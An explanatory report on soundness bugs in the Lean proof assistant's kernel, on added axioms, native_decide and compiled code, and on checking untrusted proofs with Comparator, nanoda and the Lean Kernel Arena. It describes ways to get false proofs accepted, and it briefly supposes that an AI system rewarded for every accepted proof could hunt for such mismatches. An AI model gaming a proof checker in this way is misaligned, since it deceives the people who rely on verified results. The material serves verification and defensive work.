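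Lean 4 was a rewrite of almost everything in Lean except the kernel, which kept its C++ code and gained features for speed. These included large-number arithmetic, primitive projections (a built-in way to read one field of a structure), and nested inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type, as when a tree's constructor takes a list of trees. The new features introduced some soundness bugs, including the 2022 arithmetic bug and another that Carneiro found while preparing to prove his own checker correct.

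The rewrite also made the old external checkers unusable. Lean4Lean was the first complete replacement, so for some time Lean's kernel grew more complicated without a complete second checker. Carneiro calls this a cautionary tale. He thinks that knowing about an earlier system's mistakes and trying harder isn't enough to avoid them, and that developers need a process that prevents or catches errors.

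### An AI search in March 2026

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin tested how well an AI model could search for soundness bugs. He used Claude Opus 4.6, about 72 hours of compute, and hints from experts about where to look. The model produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq. It found none in Lean's official kernel, two in the independent checker nanoda, and one in Carneiro's lean4lean.

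If each of the seven came from a separate bug, the search found as many bugs as would have been found in about seven years at Rocq's earlier rate. This suggests the earlier rate mostly measured how many bugs people happened to notice.

The results are weaker evidence on whether Lean is sounder than Rocq. The hints for Rocq were more precise, so the model had a better idea of where to look. Lean's official kernel also had at least one undiscovered soundness bug for most of March, despite the zero in the results. The faulty equality cache was already in version 4.28.0, which was the current version from 17 February until 4.29.0 came out on 27 March, according to Lean's list of releases (2026).

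The three bugs in nanoda and lean4lean show that independent checkers can have errors of their own, so they need the same scrutiny as the official kernel.

### Lean from July to September 2026

The first Lean fix of the summer came on 22 July, in version 4.32.1. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. When the kernel checks a function, it records each input as a variable with a type and then checks the body. No such variable should remain afterwards, because a leftover, or loose, variable amounts to an assumption that nobody has to justify. The kernel rejected loose variables in definitions and theorems but not in opaque declarations, whose contents later proofs cannot unfold.

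According to Lean's release notes for 4.32.1 (2026), a malicious metaprogram could use this bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a metaprogram already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, so the bug did not make a new kind of attack possible. It did not affect Comparator, the Lean developers' tool for checking a possibly dishonest proof against a trusted statement.

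Three days later, Ramana Kumar published the false Collatz disproof, which relied on a more serious bug in how Lean handled nested inductive types. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), the bug could be exploited even through Comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for mistakes with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity, and the developers fixed every mistake it found. De Moura cited this search in his reply to Paulson.

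Lean's release notes for 4.33.0, dated 10 August 2026, list twelve kernel changes, including the two fixes already released in July. The notes label five of these changes as fixes for soundness problems, two of which affected users of Comparator.

| What was missing | Who found it | Affected Comparator users? |
|---|---|---|
| A check for loose variables in opaque declarations | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
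| A type check on some parameters of nested inductive types | Kumar, with AI assistance | Yes |
| A safeguard in the module system, which controls what one file can use from another | Selsam, with an OpenAI model | No |
| Recognition that some universe levels can turn out to be the level of `Prop` | Selsam, with an OpenAI model | Yes |
| A ban on names that clash with ones the kernel makes up for nested inductive types | Selsam, with an OpenAI model | No |

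A sixth change adds more checks for loose variables and is listed in the notes as a fix for a "possible soundness issue". Two others correct errors not known to affect soundness. The remaining four harden the kernel, for example by making it check more of its assumptions explicitly.

The entry about universe levels involves a rule that also matters for a later bug. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let ordinary data depend on how a proposition was proved. Suppose a function took a proof of "A or B" and returned 0 if the proof went through A and 1 if it went through B. If A and B are both true, "A or B" has proofs of both kinds. Because Lean treats these proofs as equal, the function's results would also have to be equal, which would make 0 equal to 1.

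The kernel prevents this by limiting what a function may compute from a proof, so it must recognize every type that is a proposition or could become one. These types are not always obvious, because a type's universe level can be an expression with variables in it. *Lean4Lean* describes an operation on two levels that gives 0, the level of `Prop`, whenever the second level is 0. An expression built this way can look like the level of an ordinary data type but become the level of `Prop` when its variables are filled in. Before version 4.33.0, the kernel missed some expressions that could become the level of `Prop`.

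Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`, including one in the equality cache. Selsam had reported all three, this time using OpenAI's internal models.

Another bug broke the rule about proofs and data in a different way. The kernel has a function that decides whether a term is a proposition. When this function couldn't determine which universe the term's type belonged to, it returned "not a proposition" instead of rejecting the term, so the kernel skipped the check that stops people from reading data out of proofs. The checker nanoda also accepted the false proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have the bug.

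The last of the three was in the runtime, the software that supports Lean programs while they run. The official kernel uses it to manage memory. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, and the runtime did not check for overflow. If a count passed its maximum of about 4.3 billion, it wrapped around, and the runtime could free memory that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, someone could use this to prove `False`. The runtime now freezes an object's count instead of letting it wrap. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were not affected.

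In the same release, the developers added checks that would catch some errors even if they had missed the underlying cause. The kernel now type-checks the recursors it generates. It also checks that each computation rule gives a result of the type the recursor should return. Checking only that the result has some valid type could miss a rule that leaves out an induction hypothesis, because such a rule can produce an unfinished function, which is a valid object of the wrong type. Version 4.35.0, from October, includes a variant of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator. According to de Moura, this makes the checker stop when memory becomes corrupted, when it might otherwise return a wrong answer without warning.

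A false proof can appear to pass in Lean without the kernel being at fault. In September the security company Trail of Bits described a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as checked. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to Lean's function for cutting strings, which the company was reviewing with GPT-5.6, and stresses that the kernel was sound in this respect.

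### What do bug counts show?

Between 22 July and 14 September, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness problems, counting the one in the runtime. At the rate Paulson gives, Isabelle would take about eighty years to have that many. The counts depend on much more than the quality of the code, so they don't show that Lean is hundreds of times less reliable.

Kernel size is one factor. By Wiedijk's old line counts, Rocq's kernel is almost three times as long as Isabelle's, while its reported bug rate before 2026 was about ten times as high. Per thousand lines, Rocq's rate was still three to four times as high. The many features built into Rocq's kernel, which Paulson objects to, may explain part of the difference. But the bug counts also come from different kinds of record, a tally in a blog post and a list that developers maintain, and a project that keeps such a list will probably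 record more bugs.

People also count different things. Stérin counted proofs of `False`, whereas Lean's release notes count fixes. These methods can give different totals, since an OpenAI agent built two distinct exploits from the equality cache alone. De Moura groups six changes from the August release as fixes for programming mistakes found in Selsam's search, but the release notes label only three of them definite soundness problems.

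The number of errors found in a proof checker probably depends most on how hard people search. Some of the errors found in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026 had been there for months or longer, and people found them when they had stronger models and a reason to look. A high count after an intensive search may even be a good sign, since the developers have fixed those bugs, while a system that nobody has searched as hard may still have its own. Paulson does not treat Isabelle's record as a guarantee. He wrote in July that, for all he knew, someone would discover "a new and monstrous bug" the next day.

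Years of heavy use may not have tested for these errors, because mathematicians write ordinary source code, which Lean's elaborator turns into well-formed input for the kernel. In the Collatz case, the elaborator would have caught the bad argument, so the author had to use a metaprogram to send the declaration straight to the kernel. Triggering the bugs fixed in September also required deliberately constructed input. Millions of proofs written in good faith could pass through the kernel without reaching the faulty code, so a long record of use is good evidence that the kernel checks such proofs correctly, but weak evidence that it rejects proofs designed to exploit a bug.

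These bugs seem to have done little damage to the existing libraries. Con-leche, the checker with the consistency proof, accepts all of Mathlib, so Mathlib's theorems did not depend on any of these bugs unless an error in con-leche's compiler or runtime affected the check. Breitner also writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

The LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* describes its author's bet that within a year someone will produce a false Lean proof that gets past both human and AI reviewers. Reviewers of the Collatz disproof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. But people are suspicious of a disproof of a famous conjecture, and hardly anyone would look as closely at a routine lemma in the middle of a long proof about software.

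## What do added axioms and compiled evaluation bring into the trusted base?

Lean can accept a proof of a false theorem even if its kernel has no bugs, because the author can declare a false axiom. Mathematicians add axioms for a few principles they need that Lean's type theory can't prove, and engineers add them to use the results of computations that would take the kernel too long to repeat. Lean records which axioms each proof uses, so readers can decide whether to accept them.

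### Lean's three standard axioms

Propositional extensionality, or `propext`, makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Lean states it as `(a ↔ b) → a = b`, and it lets a proof replace a proposition with an equivalent one anywhere in a larger expression. Lean's *Axioms and Computation* justifies it by the set-theoretic reading, in which every false proposition stands for the empty set and every true one for the same one-element set.

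`Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat different objects as the same. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, we want 4 and 11 to count as one object. Given a type and a relation r between its members, Lean builds a new type, the quotient, and a function `Quot.mk r` that sends each member to its class. The axiom is `r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b`, so related members have equal classes. Without it, the quotient could be a copy of the original type in which 4 and 11 were still different. Set theory already has such quotients as sets of equivalence classes.

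This axiom also implies that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. The proof takes the quotient of the functions by the relation "agrees on every input". If f and g agree everywhere, the axiom makes their classes equal. All functions in a class give the same outputs, so the class itself can be applied to an input and therefore determines a single function. Since f and g have equal classes, they are equal.

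`Classical.choice` is Lean's version of the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use freely. It has the type `Nonempty α → α`, so it takes a proof that a type has a member and produces a member, although the proof carries no information about which one. Lean can't run it as a program, so programmers must mark any definition that gets data from it as `noncomputable`.

The three axioms together imply the law of excluded middle, that every proposition p is either true or false. The proof, known as Diaconescu's theorem, is surprisingly indirect:

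1. Let U contain every proposition x for which "x = True, or p" holds, and let V contain every x for which "x = False, or p" holds. U contains True and V contains False, so neither is empty.
2. Use choice to pick a member u of U and a member v of V.
3. By the definitions of U and V, either p holds, or u is True and v is False. So either p holds or u and v differ.
4. If p holds, U and V both contain every proposition. Extensionality for propositions and functions then makes U and V equal, so choice picks the same member from both, and u = v.
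5. So if u and v differ, p is false. Together with step 3, this gives "p or not p".

Constructive mathematicians object to this kind of reasoning because they want a proof that something exists to provide a way of finding it. A Lean theorem that a number exists may give no method for computing it. That limits the theorem's uses, but someone who accepts ordinary set theory has no reason to think the theorem false.

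### Unfinished proofs and axiom listings

Lean users often write `sorry` where a proof is missing, so they can work on the rest of the file first. Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which supplies a member of any type and so a proof of any proposition. Lean warns about each `sorry` where it occurs, but not about theorems that cite an unfinished lemma. According to Lean's manual, the editor shows blue double check marks beside a proved theorem even if the theorem depends on unfinished lemmas.

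The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. For a finished proof in ordinary mathematics, the list should contain nothing beyond `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof or something it depends on is unfinished. A name containing `_native` means that the proof relies on compiled code, and any other name is an axiom that somebody declared. Lean's *Axioms* shows how a project can store the expected list and have Lean report an error if it changes, so that an updated library can't add an axiom unnoticed.

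The list of axioms describes one particular proof, and another proof of the same theorem may need fewer. Parsa (2025), in *Omega adds unnecessary axioms*, found that a proof of a simple fact about adding natural numbers depended on all three standard axioms. The `omega` tactic for integer arithmetic had introduced them, and another proof of the same fact needed only `propext`.

Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`. Rocq's logic doesn't include excluded middle, so users who want it import it as an axiom, and the command lists it. Optional axioms can have unintended consequences. For example, according to Rocq's *Library Stdlib.Logic.ClassicalFacts*, adding excluded middle makes any two proofs of the same proposition equal, a rule that Lean has built in.

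Isabelle's counterpart to an added axiom is an oracle, a registered function that creates theorems without using the kernel's inference rules. Isabelle's `sorry`, for example, uses an oracle. Isabelle labels each theorem an oracle creates with the oracle's name and tracks the label through later proofs. The command `thm_oracles` lists the oracles a theorem depends on.

Most people don't run these commands on every theorem. They rely on the build, which checks the whole project, to stop at anything unfinished. Isabelle's build normally rejects `sorry`, but in Isabelle2025-1, released in December 2025, the build accepted it. Makarius (2026), in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, traced this to a default setting that made the build treat commands as if a user had typed them interactively. The developers released a replacement in January. The kernel was working correctly, but for a few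 weeks a successful build did not show that a project's proofs were complete.

### Three ways an added axiom can mislead

Someone who finds an unfamiliar axiom in a listing needs to rule out that it is inconsistent, that it is consistent but false in its intended reading, or that it assumes the result being proved.

An inconsistent axiom can look reasonable. Lean's *Axioms* gives an example from the theory of programming languages. In some languages, a function that works on lists of any type can reorder, drop or repeat the elements but can't find out what they are. For such a function f, applying another function g to every element before running f gives the same result as applying g afterwards. Someone might want to add this as an axiom.

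In Lean, however, excluded middle lets us define a function f that checks the type of a list's elements, returning the empty list if they are natural numbers and the original list otherwise. Let g map the only member of a one-element type to 42, and start with a list containing just that member. Applying g to each element first gives [42], which f turns into the empty list. Applying f first changes nothing, and g then gives [42]. The new axiom would make these two results equal, and `False` follows. The contradiction comes from combining the axiom with Lean's standard ones, so nobody would find it by looking at the new axiom alone.

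An axiom can also be consistent but false of the thing it describes. Suppose an engineer declares a number `bufferSize`, adds the axiom `bufferSize = 4096`, and proves that a message of 3,000 bytes fits in a device's buffer. The axiom can't introduce a contradiction, because replacing `bufferSize` with 4096 everywhere turns the axiom into the provable statement `4096 = 4096`. But if the real buffer holds only 2,048 bytes, the message doesn't fit. Searching for a proof of `False` wouldn't reveal this mistake, so someone has to check the device itself.

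An axiom that assumes the result it is used to prove may still be true. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a file adds the axiom that every whole number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Take any even number n greater than 2. By the axiom, n + 2 is the sum of three primes. Three odd numbers can't add up to an even number, so one of the primes is 2, and n is the sum of the other two. This proof is valid and takes several steps, but the axiom is Goldbach's conjecture in another form, so anyone who doubts the conjecture should doubt the axiom equally.

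Lean can't detect any of these problems by itself. An author can make an assumption easier to notice by writing it into the theorem as a hypothesis instead of declaring it as an axiom, because everyone who reads the statement will see it. But the axiom listing doesn't include hypotheses, so readers still need to check the statement even when the listing is clean. For example, Lean reports no axioms for the theorem that if 1 = 2 then 3 = 4.

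### Compiled evaluation as a source of axioms

A program can settle some propositions by calculation, such as the claim that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. Lean's tactic `decide` proves such a claim by evaluating a procedure that returns true or false. With the option `+kernel`, the kernel does the evaluation, which adds nothing to the trusted base but can be very slow. Some recursive definitions also require the kernel to evaluate a proof to compute a value, and the kernel can get stuck if that proof contains an axiom, because there is no rule for computing with the axiom.

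Native evaluation avoids both problems. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the procedure to machine code and runs it. If the answer is "true", Lean adds an axiom that asserts this answer, and the kernel checks the rest of the proof using that axiom. Earlier versions used the same general axioms for every such proof, so the listing showed that a proof depended on the compiler but not which computation was responsible. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each computation would get its own axiom, and this design came into use in version 4.29.0. Readers can now look up the exact claim that each axiom asserts.

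Such an axiom is true only if the compiled program gives the same answer as the logical definition. The trusted base therefore also includes Lean's compiler, its runtime and any hand-written replacements for functions. Programmers can speed up a program by telling the compiler to run a different function, often written in C, in place of the one in the logical definition. Lean doesn't require a proof that the two functions agree, and any library can add more replacements.

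In *Trusting native_decide*, Voss (2025) asked how confident people were that the replacements in Lean's core were consistent. Mario Carneiro answered, "it's definitely not". He considered the compiler "unsound by design", much as the list of possible axioms is inconsistent because it includes `sorryAx`. He thought the remedy was to track which proofs rely on which risky features.

People keep finding disagreements between definitions and compiled code. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, found one in the compiler, and cmlsharp (2025), in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, found one in a replacement for a function that combines the elements of an array. The string function that Trail of Bits examined is a third case, and any one of the three is enough to prove `False`.

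| Computation | Reported by | Result by the definition | Result from compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 64-bit subtraction | Irving | 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 | 1 |
| Adding up the array 1, 2, 3 as far as position 5 | cmlsharp | 6 | 0 |
| Taking one byte of a string at an enormous position | Trail of Bits | The empty string | The whole string |

The array has only three elements, so position 5 doesn't exist. The definition stopped at the end of the array, but the replacement just returned its starting value. A fix was ready within an hour. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then found that the fixed version could crash on another out-of-range input.

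Lean's definitions treat a function as always giving the same output for the same input, but a compiled program that reads something from outside the logic, such as a random number or a clock, can give two different outputs. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, used a random byte to derive `False` in this way, and Lean's axiom listing reported no axioms. At the time, the kernel could call compiled code directly, and such a call did not always count as an axiom. Lean has since removed that mechanism.

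### Why use it, and what are the alternatives?

Native evaluation allows proofs that the kernel would be too slow to check, and its risk depends largely on who chooses the program. A developer who writes a decision procedure and runs it on ordinary inputs is unlikely to reach a mismatch by accident. Lean's manual describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside honest tactics, where the additional trusted code is large but fixed. An author who wants to cheat, or an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof, can look for a mismatch and build a proof around it. In the July 2025 discussion *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (Rute, 2025), Cameron Zwarich proposed fixing the bugs that reinforcement learning was likely to run into before those that only a deliberate attacker would find.

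Mathlib bans native evaluation. Independent checkers can't repeat the computation because they don't have Lean's compiler. They can only confirm that the rest of the proof follows from the axiom, so a second checker doesn't protect against a wrong answer from the compiled program.

One alternative is to find an answer with untrusted software and have the kernel check a certificate, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to confirm. For instance, the factors 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287 certify that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime. Finding them takes a search, but the kernel only has to multiply them. If the search program returns wrong factors, their product won't equal 2⁶⁷ − 1 and the proof will fail.

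Few problems have certificates this short. Lean's tactic `bv_decide` proves statements about fixed-width binary numbers by turning them into large logical formulas and passing these to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. When the solver finds that there are none, it produces a certificate, which a checker written in Lean verifies. Nobody has to trust the solver, but `bv_decide` runs the checker as compiled code for speed, so the proof still contains a `_native` axiom. Running the checker in the kernel would remove the axiom but make large proofs much slower. Each kind of problem also needs its own certificate format and checker, which take work to set up.

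Jason Rute suggested other ways to reduce the need for native evaluation. People could use it in a first draft and replace it later, or write a tactic that produces ordinary proofs for the most common calculations. Developers could also make the kernel faster and prove the changes correct. Without such proofs, speeding up the kernel only moves the risk from native evaluation into the kernel, whose built-in arithmetic has had bugs before.

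Verifying the compiler itself would be harder. Voss guessed that it might take tens of millions of dollars of labour, though that was before AI systems could write millions of lines of Lean. Carneiro pointed out that Lean produces the kernel's version of a definition and the compiled version separately, from an earlier form that it doesn't store. A tool that reads only the stored files therefore lacks some of the information it would need to show that the two versions agree.

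### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

The proof that Trail of Bits published asks Lean's string-cutting function for one byte at a position far beyond the end of a string that reads "a truly marvelous proof". It then takes four steps:

1. Lean evaluates the function by its logical definition and proves that the piece is the empty string.
2. `native_decide` runs the compiled function, which returns the whole string, and adds an axiom to that effect.
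3. The empty string therefore equals a non-empty string, which is a contradiction.
4. Fermat's Last Theorem follows, as any other statement would.

Lean showed blue check marks next to the theorem. They meant only that the kernel had correctly accepted a proof from the axioms in the file, and one of those axioms was false. Running `#print axioms` on the theorem listed the three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`.

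That fourth entry shows that the proof relied on compiled code, but not whether the code was correct, because a correct proof that uses `native_decide` has an entry of the same form. To find out, a reader would have to look up what the axiom claims and check it another way, such as by evaluating the same expression in the kernel. This is feasible for a piece of a string, but not for a computation that used native evaluation because the kernel was too slow.

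The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. At very large positions, the compiled function could use memory that had already been freed. The Lean team merged a fix for this memory error about three hours after the report, but the definition and the compiled code still disagreed until a second fix five days after the report. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026) list both fixes separately from that version's kernel fixes.

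An ordinary program would hardly ever use a position that large, so ordinary tests could easily miss the disagreement. Lean also relies on tests for floating-point numbers, the approximate decimals that computers use in most scientific calculation. Before version 4.33.0, these numbers had no logical definition, so nobody could prove much about them. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) describe a new logical model, which the developers compared with the native arithmetic on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, a standard test suite. This is good evidence that the two agree on common inputs, but someone who wants to prove `False` needs only one input on which they disagree.

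### Isabelle's 2025 evaluation bug

In 2025, Isabelle had a soundness error of the same general kind in normalisation by evaluation, a method that simplifies an expression by running it as a program. The source code, *Tools/nbe.ML* by Aehlig, Nipkow and Haftmann (2025), translates the equations that define the relevant functions into ML, compiles and runs them, and turns the result back into a logical expression. An oracle then creates the theorem that the original expression equals the result. The kernel doesn't check the steps in between, so it couldn't catch the error.

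The translation has to preserve types as well as values, because a general-purpose constant can have different values at different types. For example, a constant that gives the number of members of a type is 2 for the truth values and 1 for a type with one member. If the program mixed up the two types, it could produce the equation 2 = 1. Isabelle users who don't want to trust the translation can have the simplifier do the calculation through the kernel's rules, but this is slower.

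*Normalization by Evaluation* (Aehlig and Nipkow, 2008) formalizes the method in Isabelle and proves that whenever an evaluation succeeds, the result is equivalent to the input and fully simplified. The theorem is about a mathematical model of the method, but Isabelle runs a handwritten ML program that its developers were still changing in 2025.

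## How is a proof from an untrusted source checked, and what does a second checker add?

Compiling a Lean file and checking for errors works well for proofs shared between colleagues. It isn't enough for a file from a stranger or an AI system, because compiling a Lean file runs code that its author chose. For such files, Lean's developers provide Comparator, which runs the author's code in one place and checks the resulting proof in another. Comparator can also send the proof to nanoda, a second checker that someone else wrote independently.

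### Why compiling the file is not enough

A Lean file's metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel, so they can add theorems to the environment without the kernel checking them. A hostile metaprogram could also redefine Lean's notation, so that a line that reads like Fermat's Last Theorem states something trivial. It could overwrite files on the disk, including the one with the statement, or Lean itself. Printing the theorem's axioms at the end of the file doesn't establish that the proof is valid, since code in the same process can change what Lean prints.

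Lean's developers don't regard this as a flaw in the kernel. De Moura considers it misguided to restrict metaprograms to prevent cheating, as some have suggested, because an attacker could skip the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly or by modifying memory. Mathematicians would also lose a lot, since most tactics and much of Mathlib's notation are metaprograms.

Compiling a stranger's file can also put the computer at risk. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs Xena, to look at its 13 million lines of code about Fermat's Last Theorem. He put them in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can touch, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. His machine soon ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores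 and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

A sandbox protects what is outside it, but if the kernel runs inside the sandbox with the untrusted code, that code can still tamper with the kernel's result. Some false proofs also compile without any tampering, as the short "proof" from Trail of Bits did by using a false axiom.

### Comparator, step by step

The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, wrote Comparator for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematics problems and the organisers need to grade Lean proofs automatically. Lean's leaderboard for AI formalisation also requires solutions to pass Comparator.

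The user starts with a trusted file, `Challenge.lean`, which states the theorem and has a `sorry` in place of the proof. The stranger supplies `Solution.lean`, with the same theorem and a real proof. A short configuration file names the theorems to compare and the axioms that the proof may use, normally Lean's three standard ones. Lean's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

1. Comparator compiles the challenge file in a sandbox. Programs in the sandbox can read any file but can write to little besides the project's build directory.
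2. A program called lean4export, also in a sandbox, turns the compiled challenge into a text file of definitions, statements and proof terms.
3. Comparator compiles and exports the solution in the same way. The stranger's metaprograms run during this step.
4. Comparator compares the two exports. Every definition that the challenge's statement relies on has to be the same in the solution, including the basic ones that the kernel treats specially.
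5. It goes through the solution's proof and everything the proof cites, and rejects the solution if it finds an axiom that isn't on the list.
6. It sends the contents of the exported solution through Lean's kernel.
7. If the user has switched this option on, nanoda checks the export as well.

The text file is safer to load than Lean's compiled files because it only lists expressions for a checker to read, and reading it doesn't run anything. Lean maps compiled files straight into memory and follows the addresses inside them, so a doctored file might corrupt the process that loads it. Comparator therefore avoids loading them. The export program has to load them, but it does so inside the sandbox, and even if a doctored file took control of it, its output would still be text that had to pass steps 4 to 7.

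Each step stops a different kind of cheating. Suppose the challenge is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and the solution defines "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem reads the same in both files, and the solution's proof is valid under its own definition, so the kernel would accept it. Step 4 catches the changed definition. Step 5 rejects the "proof" from Trail of Bits because the axiom from `native_decide` isn't on the list, and it rejects an unfinished proof because of `sorryAx`. If a metaprogram added a theorem to the environment without the kernel checking it, the kernel first checks it at step 6, in a process where none of the solution's code has run.

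Comparator runs that last kernel check in its own process rather than a separate one. Its developers think this is safe because the worst an exported proof can do at that point is make the kernel accept something it should reject, and the same proof would have that effect on a kernel running in any other process.

A successful run shows that, according to the kernel, the solution proves the challenge's statement from the permitted axioms, provided several conditions hold. The challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build settings must be trustworthy. The user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because it could have altered the challenge. The sandbox must work, which depends on the operating system, the hardware and landrun, the tool that creates it. Landrun has a known weakness, which the recommended command works around until Linux 7.1 fixes it. A user who prefers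 not to trust landrun can compile the solution elsewhere and copy over the build directory. Finally, the kernel must be correct or, if nanoda is switched on, at least one of the kernel and nanoda must be.

Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and these are easy to game. A challenge meant to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true might require a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to a proposition called `ChallengeSolution`, which the solver has to define. The intended definition is True or False, but a solver can define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. This passes every step, because Comparator checks the definition's name and type but cannot determine whether it is the intended kind of answer. The developers therefore insist on another check of every such solution, possibly by a person.

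Comparator also can't help a reader who takes both files from the same source without reading the challenge file. The Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, for example, includes challenge files. Running Comparator on them shows that the proofs match those files, but the reader still has to find out what the files state.

### nanoda and lean4lean

Chris Bailey wrote the checker nanoda in Rust, while Lean's official kernel is in C++. Nanoda reads the same exported text but has its own implementation of the rules. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* lists cross-validation against the official kernel as one of nanoda's uses. Checking Mathlib with nanoda as well adds 16 minutes of processor time to the official kernel's 34 or so.

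Carneiro's lean4lean makes a weaker second checker, though for a reason that has nothing to do with quality. He derived it directly from the official C++ code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it "likely shares some implementation bugs" with that code and is "not really an independent implementation". If the official kernel lacks a check because its programmers overlooked something, a faithful translation lacks the check too. (Carneiro's main purpose was to have a checker that he could prove correct.)

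Both checkers also sometimes fail to accept valid proofs. Of 150 valid test proofs in November 2026, nanoda declined two and lean4lean rejected seven. These failures can't make anyone believe a false theorem, but somebody has to spend time working out whether the proof or the checker is at fault.

A second checker can catch mistakes in the first one's code, such as a missing check, a faulty cache or corrupted memory. It doesn't protect against a contradiction in Lean's logic, a false axiom on the permitted list or a wrong statement in the challenge file. It also wouldn't catch an error in how lean4export writes out the challenge's statement, because both checkers depend on that program's output.

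### The Lean Kernel Arena

Lean's developers run a public comparison of proof checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena. It had seven kernels in March 2026 and 36 entries by late November. Rust is the most common language, but some checkers are written in COBOL, TeX or assembly. Anyone can submit a checker or a test.

Each test is an exported file. In late November the arena had 97 invalid proofs, which a checker should reject, and 150 valid ones, which it should accept, up from 49 and 102 in June. Another 30 tests were corner cases for which either answer is fine. The arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed.

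The official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and twelve other entries rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Another twelve accepted none of them but declined or failed to finish some tests. The remaining nine each accepted at least one.

Those nine checkers wrongly accepted 29 proofs between them, an average of 0.3 per test. If their errors had been independent, more than two or three would rarely have failed the same test. But six accepted the same invalid proof, in a test of the computation rules of nested inductive types. Two of the six are versions of one checker, metalean, and two others share the name nanoclo, which partly explains the overlap but still leaves four projects with the same error.

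The number of entries therefore exaggerates the number of independent checkers. The official kernel appears twice, once as a stable release and once as a nightly build. The checker kefir also has two entries built from the same source code. Other entries started as forks, which are modified copies of existing checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a fork of nanoda with one shortcut. Because Lean treats any two proofs of a proposition as equal, sonanoda skips comparing the types of proofs when it compares two applications of the same function. It passed every soundness test at the time, but it would share any undiscovered bug in the rest of nanoda's code.

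Good results in the arena are also weaker evidence than they look, because the tests are public, many of them come from known bugs, and programmers use them while writing their checkers. A perfect score shows that a checker doesn't repeat known mistakes, but not how often it would accept a false proof of a kind nobody has thought of. For nanoda, the arena can't distinguish a rejection from a crash, so a few of its 97 correct answers might be crashes. A crash doesn't let a false proof through, but it doesn't show that nanoda found the error either.

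### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Computers have tried enormous numbers of cases without finding an exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda that was a week out of date accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Breitner reviewed and improved the fix, and they released it as version 4.32.2 the same day.

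The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. Suppose `Box α n` is a type of boxes that each hold one item of type α. The parameter n is supposed to be a number, but it is a phantom parameter, meaning that nothing inside a box depends on it. Now suppose the constructor of a type `Tree` takes a `Box Tree 5`. To check the definition of `Tree`, the kernel makes its own copy of `Box`, with `Tree` in place of α and 5 in place of n, and checks the copy together with `Tree`. Because n is a phantom parameter, the 5 doesn't appear in the copy.

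A 5 in that position does no harm. But the kernel checked only the copy, so it would also have accepted an expression that wasn't a number. The bad expression would have stayed in the definition of `Tree`, and with some ingenuity an author could have used it to prove `False`.

nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated bug. An expression that reads a field of a structure includes the name of the structure's type, and nanoda didn't verify this name. Jeremy Chen had reported the problem, and nanoda had a fix a week before the report about Lean. In the false disproof, the expression in the position that Lean's kernel skipped was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

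| Checker | Did it check the bad expression? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel before 4.32.2 | No | Accepted the proof |
| nanoda, a week out of date | Yes, but not the type name inside it | Accepted the proof |
| nanoda with the fix | Yes, including the type name | Would have rejected it |
| lean4lean | No, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's | Had the same bug |

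Comparator's other steps didn't catch the problem. The export recorded the bad definition faithfully, the statement was the right one, and the proof used only permitted axioms. The kernel that checked the export had the same bug as the one used to compile the file. Comparator ran nanoda only for users who had asked for it.

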